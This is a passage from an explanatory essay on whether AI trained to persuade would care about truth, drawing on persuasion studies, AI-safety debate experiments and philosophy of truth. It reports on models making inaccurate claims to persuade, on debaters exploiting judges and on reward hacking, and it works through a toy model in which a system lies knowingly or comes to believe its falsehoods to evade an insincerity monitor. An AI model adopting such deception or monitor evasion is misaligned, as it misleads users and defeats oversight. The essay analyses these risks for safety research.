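Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a listener's opinion most, then used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training for outsiders to explain the difference.

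In one exception to this pattern, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without reliably changing how persuasive the models were. A developer can therefore make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

#### Whether falsehood itself persuaded

The evidence suggests that false claims appeared as the models made more claims, not because they were more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

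The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40. A model that invented one decisive fact, as the courtroom prosecutors did, might get a different result.

Accuracy probably fell because the models ran out of facts they knew well. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is six or seven inaccurate claims. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

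On this evidence, a system rewarded only for changing beliefs would have no particular reason to say false things. It would have a reason to make many claims but no reason to check them, which is close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes.

### Speed and length

Skilled human persuaders may have learned which arguments survive scrutiny. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models from four developers with several groups of people. The best human group consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the political topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI by about 13.

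The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, though the gain may have been due to chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies.

| | Average words per reply | Average delay | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 |
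| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 |

The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but both limits restrict how much information the AI can deliver.

The number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, but participants' ratings also suggest that accuracy gave persuaders little advantage. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05), and their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

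This makes it harder to meet the condition that listeners can check claims. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean a new one roughly every 23 seconds. A participant could have looked up any one claim, but hardly all of them. Still, models didn't have to be unusually inaccurate to be persuasive, since some persuasive models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

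The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. A single conversation therefore had a modest lasting effect, but people who use an assistant every day may have many such conversations.

### How an opponent changes what pays

In all these experiments, the listener heard only one side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge does not need to spot every error, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of two debaters who disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and who show the judge small pieces of it. If one offers a piece as evidence of a dog, the other can argue that it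 shows part of a cat.

A persuader with no opponent loses nothing by telling a falsehood the listener doesn't notice, but in a debate the opponent can win by exposing it. The hypothetical evaluators described earlier accepted a well-made falsehood 80% of the time and the truth 60% of the time on questions they couldn't check. In a debate version of this example, an opponent replies to each claim, and a successful reply makes the evaluator reject it.

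| Opponent defeats a falsehood | Opponent defeats a truth | Falsehood accepted | Truth accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 80% | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 40% | 54% |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 40% | 30% |

In the middle row, telling the truth becomes the better policy. In the last row, lying is still better, because the opponent is just as good at discrediting truths as falsehoods. If opponents defeat truths 10% of the time, they must defeat falsehoods more than 32.5% of the time for honesty to be the better policy. Debate therefore depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

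When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they had tested it only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits, and they described debates in ordinary language as "proposal only". They also warned that training could be unsafe even if perfectly trained debaters would be honest.

An honest debater also needs enough computing power to answer a dishonest one, which might produce a long, complicated argument whose flaw would take enormous effort to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest side use an exponential number of computing steps. For a problem of size 20, this could mean 2²⁰, or about a million. They designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, such as 20², or 400, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. This is a mathematical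 result about formal debates, and a human judge might still fail to recognise the better argument.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debates about passages that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debates between strong models made both human judges and weaker AI judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. In the political conversations, by contrast, the changes that made a lone model more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate.

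Hiding the passage gave the debaters something definite to tell the judge, which may explain much of the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reviews earlier work and reports that debate does not consistently do better than asking the judge directly when the judge and debaters have the same information.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and a range of AI judges. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For comparison, other people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer. The table shows how often judges chose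 the right answer.

| Judge and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the decline for Gemma, a small open model. The other two changes could have been due to chance. People gained clearly more from debate than from a single adviser, but the two groups started at different levels. Their final scores differed by only about 9 points, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

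The AI judges already knew many of the facts, so debate could do little to help them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks and the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters. This limits debate's use in training, where developers would want AI judges to decide most debates because human judgement is slow and expensive.

One of their results also casts doubt on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They gave AI judges opposing beliefs and had panels of three discuss the answer after a debate. When all three were copies of the same model, an outnumbered judge who was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one who was wrong switched to it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%. This is weak evidence about debate in general,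 because the researchers implanted the beliefs through instructions and the judges may have been more committed to some of them than to others.

Researchers usually assign the debaters' positions, which tests whether judges can find the truth but not whether debaters would choose to defend it. Training experiments come closer to testing that choice. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. An opponent can make honesty more rewarding without removing every opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

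### Where persuasion and truth part

A shop assistant that cared only about selling phones would have good reason to be accurate about 5G if customers could return a phone that lacked it, or if reviews or a competitor would expose a false claim. It would have much less reason to be accurate if it were selling pensions, because the customer may not learn for decades whether the advice was good, and even then bad luck could explain a poor result. If the conversation is private, no competitor can rebut what it says.

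A persuader can partly control these conditions. It can build trust on questions that are answered quickly before moving to ones that take longer, or make claims faster than the listener can check them. Most political topics in the study of expert persuaders involved facts that people could look up, but 37 claims in one conversation left them little chance to do so. A persuader would have to rely much more on its claims being true if it could make only a few, the listener had time to check them, and an opponent could reply.

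## Whether a persuader would keep its own beliefs accurate

A persuader that makes true claims when listeners can check them, and convenient ones when they can't, has to know which claims are true. Wanting to know the truth is separate from wanting others to know it. A poker player wants to know her opponents' cards but hopes they are wrong about hers. A missionary may care deeply that others believe the truth but never examine whether what he preaches is true.

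A system that valued persuading people over informing them might therefore still form its own beliefs with great care. If it did, developers could look for a gap between what it believed and what it claimed, but they would find none if it came to believe its own arguments.

### What a persuader needs to know

Agents are usually expected to keep their beliefs accurate because accurate beliefs help achieve almost any goal. In writing about AI, this idea goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued that advanced systems will tend to model their own operation, improve themselves and act more like the rational agents of economic theory, unless something counteracts these tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that they make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals. He expected many kinds of agent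 to value information for this reason, even if their final goal was to count grains of sand.

Bostrom also describes the standard way to measure what a piece of information is worth. It is the result an agent can expect from its best decision with the information, minus the result it can expect from its best decision without it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a,x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,x)\right]$$

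Here x is the fact the agent could learn, a is the action it takes, and U measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standard. V is never negative in this model, and it is zero if the fact would never change a decision.

Suppose a shop assistant cares only about sales. The figures are invented. Half the shoppers care about price and half about the camera. A pitch about what the shopper cares about sells the phone 60% of the time, and the other pitch sells it 20%. Saying yes when a shopper asks whether the phone has 5G sells it 90% of the time, but only 40% of phones have 5G. If shoppers return phones that lack it, the assistant could instead recommend another phone, which sells half the time and is never returned.

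| What the assistant could learn | Best sales rate without knowing | Best sales rate if it knows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the shopper cares about price or the camera | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Whether the phone has 5G, if shoppers never find out | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Whether the phone has 5G, if shoppers return phones without it | 50% | 66% | 16 points |

An assistant that sells phones has a strong reason to understand its customers, but it has a reason to learn the truth about the phones only when a mistake would lose it a sale.

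Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They offer it a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, a persuader might have to choose between getting a listener to accept a claim in at least seven of ten conversations and getting the listener to accept it in fewer than seven. Its choice indicates which result is more likely, and enough choices of this kind give an estimate of the underlying probability P. The error in that estimate is at most

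$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 50% and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, being able to handle goals of 101 steps guarantees an estimate of P within 10 percentage points, and being able to handle 401 steps guarantees one within 5. An agent that is good at long plans must therefore have learned how its environment responds, regardless of how its developers trained it.

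The guarantee does not hold for an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, because even if its choices are perfect, they put no useful limits on the probabilities. A model rewarded only for a listener's next reaction might therefore persuade people without learning much about how they think. The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a listener's mind does not fit that description. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and randomness, and to less general agents. But if a system is competent only at persuading people, the theorem seems to imply that it must have a good model of its listeners, and does not establish what the system knows about the subjects it discusses.

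### Whether a false belief can stay isolated

In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes harder for it to understand its audience well and still be wrong about its subject. They imagine developers trying to make an AI believe that the Earth is flat by training it on texts in which only flat-Earthers discuss the matter. This might work while the AI is immature. But the Earth's roundness also affects how distant ships look on the horizon and how shadows fall, and Eratosthenes used shadows to calculate the Earth's circumference. An AI that is good at prediction notices when things don't fit and looks for the reason, so it would eventually discover the error. Developers could prevent this only by damaging the abilities that make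 the AI useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a far-future civilisation that really understood minds could build a brilliant mind with one fixed false belief, but that developers are unlikely to manage it with anything like today's methods.

The argument is strongest for facts with many consequences. A system could be wrong about thousands of details, such as whether one model of phone has 5G, without running into a contradiction, because such details affect little else. The effect of a tax cut on wages has many consequences, but the evidence is noisy enough that a system could hold a mistaken view for years. A persuader may spend much of its time on questions like these.

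Other critics question the general claim that capable systems will seek accurate beliefs. Omohundro relied on a theorem that an agent can be exploited if its decisions don't amount to maximising expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem doesn't show that an AI will be driven to become rational. *Superintelligence 9*, a forum post about Bostrom's ideas, adds that an agent may get what it wants without true beliefs. It compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, which some false beliefs might help.

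Bostrom allows for exceptions. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He also points out that the formula for the value of information assumes that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. If they can, knowing the truth may be a disadvantage.

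### Trivers and self-deception

The biologist Robert Trivers built a theory of self-deception on that disadvantage. He first stated it in a sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Pinker (2011) quotes that sentence with admiration in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*. Animals often deceive one another, so natural selection favours those that can spot deceit. A deceiver who knows the truth may reveal it through "the subtle signs of self-knowledge". Selection should therefore favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives and some of the facts.

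In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) add that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of lying and may face milder retaliation if they are caught. They argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind has divisions, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memories. Few studies had tested whether self-deception helps people fool others, so their evidence was mostly about what happens within a person.

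Pinker accepts the theory for cases where an audience is looking for deceit, but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. Suppose a man checks his thermometer each morning but dresses too warmly. He could alter the thermometer to show 70°F when it is 65°F, or he could change his rule about when to wear a sweater. The altered thermometer would solve the clothing problem, but it would also show 35°F on a 30°F night, and he would leave his potted plants out to freeze. When several decisions depend on the same information, it is better to change one decision rule than to falsify the information.

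Similarly, a shop assistant that came to believe every phone had 5G might sell more phones, but if it also ordered stock, it would order the wrong ones. A model trained only to sell makes no other decision that the false belief could affect. Pinker notes that if only one decision uses a piece of information, a system doesn't need to represent that information separately, because it can go straight from the situation to the response. Such a model would tell shoppers that a phone had 5G without having any belief about whether it did, which is closer to indifference to truth than to self-deception.

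Training, like natural selection, acts on behaviour, so Trivers's argument could apply to an AI system if three conditions hold. First, evaluators or monitoring tools must penalise the insincerity they detect. Second, knowing the truth must make the system's insincerity easier to detect. This isn't obvious for a model that replies in text, without a face or voice to reveal it, though a tool that reads the model's internal activity might find signs there. Third, false beliefs about the subject must do little harm to the rest of the system's work.

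The earlier example of invented evaluators, who accept a well-made falsehood 80% of the time and the truth 60% of the time, can show how these conditions interact. Suppose a monitor catches some of the falsehoods a model knowingly tells and cancels the reward for them. The monitor doesn't catch a model that believes its falsehoods, but the false beliefs cause mistakes elsewhere that reduce the model's reward by either 0.05 or 0.25.

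| Share of knowing falsehoods caught | Tells falsehoods knowingly | Tells the truth | Believes its falsehoods, cost 0.05 | Believes its falsehoods, cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Without a monitor for insincerity, the model does best by knowingly telling falsehoods. If false beliefs barely reduce the model's reward, even a weak monitor makes believing the falsehoods more rewarding than knowingly telling them, and a stronger monitor doesn't help. This is the "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues warned about. If false beliefs greatly reduce the model's reward, the strong monitor makes telling the truth the best policy. Monitoring for insincerity therefore works well only when something else penalizes false beliefs.

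### Reasoning as a tool for argument

One-sided reasoning can also lead a person to believe something false without ever having known the truth. Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that human reasoning tends to be one-sided because it evolved mainly to produce and judge arguments.

Mercier and Sperber observe that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it, and that dishonest speakers threaten this benefit. Listeners protect themselves by adjusting how much they trust each speaker and by checking new claims against what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by starting from premises they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent. Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning developed to construct such arguments and to assess other people's. This would explain why people do poorly on standard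 reasoning tests but argue skilfully when they have someone to convince, and why they look mainly for support for what they already think. People look for this support even when reasoning alone if they expect to have to defend their opinions, which can allow false beliefs to persist.

The main rival view, which goes back to the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning exists to improve a person's own knowledge and decisions. Mercier and Sperber agree that it can do this, but they doubt that these occasional benefits explain why people evolved to reason, since reasoning also introduces new mistakes and tends to rationalise intuitions instead of correcting them. Their argument isn't decisive, because an ability that evolved to improve knowledge and decisions could still be biased.

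Their theory also covers only part of how people form beliefs. They distinguish reasoning, in which a person consciously considers reasons for a conclusion, from the unconscious inference behind perception and understanding other people. Someone could therefore see a situation accurately and still, when reasoning about it, argue for a side they had already chosen.

Although a language model has not evolved among dishonest speakers, training could give it a similar bias by rewarding any reasoning that leads to answers people accept. For that to distort its beliefs, the model would also have to use this reasoning when forming them, and its errors would have to have few consequences for it. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings came close to this when it justified harmful advice in its private reasoning. Training on mathematics and code should have the opposite effect,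 since a clever argument for a wrong answer gets no reward. A model with both kinds of training might reason carefully about equations but argue one-sidedly about topics such as pensions.

### Evidence that models' beliefs move

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' views change as text builds up in their context (the conversation and documents in their current input). They asked each model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again.

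In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind, using a technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. These tasks covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with a possibly unsafe request. In two other tasks, models either read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures or researched those topics on the web. They then answered 51 questions about issues such as gun control.

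Geng and colleagues measured a model's stated belief by asking it to choose between two positions. They measured its behaviour by giving it a task and judging which position its action implied. A model that says it supports veganism, for instance, might not choose a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's stated belief changed, followed by the percentage in which its behaviour changed.

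| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7, 40.6 | 72.7, 43.3 | 13.5, 10.1 | 1.7, 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9, 40.0 | 27.2, 37.8 | 18.4, 17.8 | 10.6, 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4, 23.9 | 37.8, 25.0 | 12.2, 9.1 | 10.1, 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4, 17.8 | 24.4, 19.4 | 6.7, 15.6 | 5.3, 10.8 |

Geng and colleagues tested Grok 4 only on reading and research. After reading, it changed its stated belief in 27.2% of cases, the most of any model. Reading tended to move models towards the politics of the text. Web research had less effect, perhaps because the research tool gave the models short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

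Stated belief and behaviour often changed by different amounts. GPT-5 changed its answers more than its actions in debate, while Claude did the reverse, so anyone who only asked Claude for its views would have underestimated the change. In the persuasion task, most changes in stated belief came in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues caution that neither measure necessarily matches what a model believes internally.

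Geng and colleagues also ran a smaller test of whether the models were responding to relevant information in what they read. Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, and the figure was still 90% when the 200 sentences most closely related to the political questions were blanked out. For other texts and for DeepSeek, blanking out sentences raised or lowered the figure without a clear pattern. They conclude that the overall framing of the texts mattered more than specific information. If so, the models were partly adopting the outlook of what they read, which is a poor way to keep beliefs accurate.

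Moral dilemmas and political questions have no agreed answers, however, so a change of view isn't necessarily a mistake. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* used questions with known answers and exposed models to up to four rounds of misinformation. After each round, it asked the original question separately and recorded which answer the model gave the higher probability, because a model can reject an argument in its reply to the persuader while shifting towards it. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer on 16% of general factual questions and 57% of medical ones. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, did so on about 96% and 98%.

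Larger models didn't always resist persuasion better. On average, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted it less well than the 7-billion-parameter version. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect immature systems to accept falsehoods, so these results don't refute their view, but the results show that a model can start with a correct belief and abandon it under pressure.

The evidence that a model can come to believe its *own* arguments is weaker. In the debates, each model argued one side while reading its opponent's case, and Geng and colleagues counted any change from the model's original position, so their results can't separate the effect of making an argument from the effect of reading one. They also measured changes immediately after the debates. Text in a model's context doesn't alter the model itself, so the changes might disappear in a new conversation. The courtroom prosecutors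 that grew worse at recognising their own fabrications provide more relevant evidence, because training had altered those models.

### Knowing the truth or believing the argument

Suppose two AI shop assistants both tell a customer that a phone has 5G when it doesn't. The first knows the phone lacks 5G and lies to make the sale. The second has made this claim to win sales for so long that it now believes it.

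| | Knows the truth | Believes its own argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence that the phone has 5G | 5% | 95% |
| What it tells the customer | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| What it does when asked to list all 5G phones for the shop's own records | Leaves the phone out | Includes the phone |
| Gap between belief and claim | Large | None |

A developer could in principle catch the first assistant by comparing what it believes with what it says. The assistant uses its knowledge to decide which claims need care, so that knowledge must exist somewhere in the system and affect its other behavior, such as the list of phones. In practice, a capable persuader might also mislead a developer who asks what it believes.

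The same comparison would reveal nothing wrong with the second assistant, which is sincere but wrong, like the imaginary LatGPT that deferred to the Pope. Looking inside the system would reveal the truth only if some part of it had kept an accurate record. Pinker reserves the term self-deception for a mind that holds both an accurate and an inaccurate version of the facts, with the part that has the accurate version controlling what the other part learns. A developer might still find the accurate version in a system like that, but not in one that has only a single biased belief.

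Better evidence might correct the second assistant if it still responded to evidence. A test report would correct an assistant that had merely picked up a false belief, but one that had learned to reason like an advocate might look for faults in the report. Developers could also compare the model with an earlier copy, since a belief that changed during training without new evidence would be suspicious. Otherwise, they would have to check the system's beliefs against the facts. That is easy for beliefs about a phone but much harder for beliefs about a thirty-year investment, where training would also penalize a false belief least.

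## Truth as agreement and truth as doctrine

Whether a phone has 5G depends on its hardware, so an AI shop assistant that sincerely believes a phone has it is mistaken if the phone doesn't. But a system could learn a different standard of truth. On a social conception, a claim counts as true because a community accepts or would accept it. On an ideological conception, it counts as true because it fits a doctrine or serves a cause or authority. Persuasion and truth would then conflict much less, because convincing the right people of a claim would help make it true by that standard.

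### What a persuader could make true

On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches the world, so a salesman cannot make it true that a phone has a 5G modem just by convincing people that it does. He might persuade an engineer to fit one, and a rumour that a bank is about to fail can start a panic that ruins it. In both cases, people's actions make the claim true, and their agreement alone would not have been enough.

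The main rival is the coherence theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a true claim, on this theory, as one that coheres with some specified set of other claims. Consistency alone is too weak a test, because "the phone is black" and "the phone is white" could each be consistent with the set, yet they can't both be true. More plausible versions require the set to entail the claim, or the claims to explain and support one another. Versions also differ over whose beliefs make up the set. It could be the largest consistent set of beliefs that people hold now, what people would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe.

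Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth in 1907 on the grounds that even a plain falsehood coheres with some set of claims. For example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" would cohere with the claims in an invented biography. Coherence theorists can reply that nobody believes those claims. This answers the objection, but it also means that, under the version of the theory based on present beliefs, a persuader could make it true that Austen was hanged by getting enough people to believe the whole biography, including the trial and the execution.

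Coherence theorists defend their view by pointing out that we can't step outside our beliefs to compare them with the world, so we can only check one belief against others. But a claim may match the world even if we can't know that it does. Coherence may also be a good but fallible test of truth without being what makes a claim true. Agreement among doctors can likewise be fallible evidence for a claim about a medicine without making the claim true. A system that treats their agreement as what makes the claim true can't allow that the doctors might be wrong.

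Pragmatists connect truth with inquiry or practical success, but the two best-known early pragmatists differ greatly on how far a persuader could make a claim true by getting people to believe it. Charles Sanders Peirce, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), wrote in 1878 that a true opinion is one "fated to be ultimately agreed to" by everyone who investigates. He later explained that he meant the result inquiry would reach if it could go on indefinitely. A persuader could convince everyone alive that the phone has 5G, and the claim would still be false, because people who kept testing the phone would find that it doesn't. The persuader could at most destroy every phone of that model and every record of it, so that no investigation could settle the question. Critics cite such "buried secrets" as an objection to Peirce, since most of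 us think the phone either had 5G or didn't.

William James wrote in 1907 that truth "is only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Suppose a customer wrongly believes that his phone supports 5G. He never goes anywhere with 5G coverage, and he enjoys owning what he takes to be a modern phone. His belief is useful to him, so on a crude reading of James it is true. Russell replied that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are not. James had added the condition "in the long run and on the whole", and he insisted that his account was realistic. But he never specified how long the long run was, and a persuader could make a belief useful by rewarding the people who hold it.

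Richard Rorty went further in 1979, suggesting that truth is no more than what our peers will "let us get away with saying". He later admitted that the phrase was provocative. He also recognised that it leaves out one use of "true", which is to warn people that a justified claim may still not be true. Hilary Putnam tried to keep that warning by identifying truth with what people could justifiably assert under ideal conditions. He moved away from this view partly because it was hard to see how anyone could establish that conditions were ideal.

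| What makes a claim true | What settles whether the phone has 5G | What a persuader could do to make "yes" true |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The hardware | Nothing, short of getting someone to change the hardware |
| Coherence with present beliefs | What people now believe | Change this belief and enough of the beliefs around it |
| James's usefulness | Whether the belief works out well in the long run | Make the belief pay |
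| Peirce's end of inquiry | What investigators would eventually conclude | Almost nothing, though destroying evidence could leave the question open for ever |
| Rorty's slogan | What one's peers accept | Persuade the peers |
| Authority | An official ruling | Persuade the officials |

Persuasion is most valuable in the last two rows. If the agreement of 1,000 people decides what is true, a persuader may have to win over most of them, but if a committee of nine decides, persuading five members is enough.

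### When an authority decides

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce described how a state can settle opinion by creating an institution that repeats official doctrines, teaches them to the young and prevents anyone from teaching the opposite. He credited this "method of authority" with keeping whole societies in agreement for centuries. But he saw that a state using it can't discover its own mistakes, because "the only test on that method is what the state thinks". Scientists, by contrast, can discover that they have applied their method badly, because they test their beliefs against something "upon which our thinking has no effect".

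Peirce thought authority would eventually fail for two reasons. No institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will notice that other countries and other centuries have believed different things. Language models could weaken the first limit. A nineteenth-century ministry couldn't supervise every conversation about farming or medicine, but a government that controlled the training of a widely used model could influence its answers on almost anything. The second limit would remain as long as people could read foreign books or consult foreign models.

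The career of Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, shows how far authority can go against the evidence. He promoted vernalisation, which involves moistening and chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers can sow them in spring. The effect is real, and botanists knew of it before him. But he also claimed that plants could pass on changes they acquired in this way, and he rejected genetics as bourgeois and idealist. Much of his evidence for higher yields came from questionnaires filled in by collective farms, which had good reason to report success. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him, was arrested in 1940 and died in prison in 1943.

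In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Several geneticists then publicly withdrew their objections, although nobody had shown them a new experiment. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and Lysenko kept much of his influence until the mid-1960s. He didn't need to convince biologists in general because he had the support of Stalin and the party leadership. The party controlled which claims people could safely make and which results they reported, but not how wheat inherits its characteristics. A language model learns from the claims people make and the results they report.

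In a 1976 interview, Michel Foucault described such arrangements more generally. He argued that every society has a "regime of truth", meaning the kinds of statement it accepts as true, the procedures it uses to separate true statements from false ones, and the standing of the people whose job is to say which are which. The Soviet academy fits this description, as do medical journals and courts. On a more cautious reading, Foucault was describing how claims come to *count* as true, which leaves open whether they match the world. Readers often take him to make the stronger claim that power creates truth. On either reading, a persuader has reason to target the few people whose word a society accepts, because winning them over takes less effort than convincing everyone separately.

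### How a model could learn the wrong standard

Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, examined how OpenAI made InstructGPT and found several notions of truth mixed together. They compared pretraining to a consensus theory, since a claim that appears often in the training text becomes a more likely output. They also found something like coherence in how well a continuation fits the preceding text. When they gave the model the premises "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", it assigned a probability of 99.12% to "mortal" as the completion of the conclusion.

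The later training added other standards. OpenAI employed 40 English-speaking labellers to compare answers and asked them to favour those that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Rewarding helpfulness resembles James's view that true ideas are useful ones. The labellers also introduced correspondence, because they knew that objects fall and that unicorns don't exist. When they weren't experts on a subject, they had to judge whether an answer fitted what they already knew. Munn and colleagues add a fifth notion, social construction, on which truth emerges from institutions and relations of power. People at OpenAI chose the text, wrote the labellers' instructions and decided whose feedback mattered.

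This is a useful account of where a model's answers come from, but it doesn't establish what standard of truth the model applies. A child learns almost everything about geography from other people, yet she can understand that a river would stay where it is even if they were all wrong about it. Similarly, training on what people say could produce a model that treats their statements as evidence about the world.

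In a small test that illustrates the gap, Munn and colleagues submitted the phrase "Two plus two equals" 100 times to GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of different sizes. Larger models answered wrongly more often, in up to a quarter of cases. Munn and colleagues attribute this to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the ruling Party can require people to believe that the answer is five. A base model that continues the phrase with "five" may be predicting a quotation. The wrong answers nearly disappeared in models trained on human feedback. ChatGPT always answered "four", but it correctly answered "five" when asked what the Party in the novel would announce, so it could evidently separate the sum from the Party's version of it.

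Training on an official answer key would make that separation harder to maintain. Suppose a developer grades a model's answers against a government reference work that is right about 95% of questions. A model that knows and reports every fact will score about 95%, while one that predicts what the reference work says will score 100%. The more the first model knows, the more reliably it loses marks on the other 5%. The first model corresponds to the direct translator described by Christiano and colleagues, and the second to their human simulator, with an institution in place of the human.

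The model that predicts the reference work could know that the book is wrong and repeat it anyway, as a pupil might in an exam. Training would produce a social or ideological conception of truth only if the model also came to rely on the book's claims when forming its own expectations and plans.

### Why predicting text may teach a model about reality

There is a good argument that pretraining pushes against this, because a model can't predict text well if it tracks only what the people in the text believe. Imagine a story in which everyone in a shop thinks the last phone is in the storeroom, but a thief took it during the night. A customer asks for the phone and the manager goes to fetch it. The story will almost certainly continue with an empty shelf, even though no character expected that. To predict this, a model has to track where the phone is separately from where people think it is.

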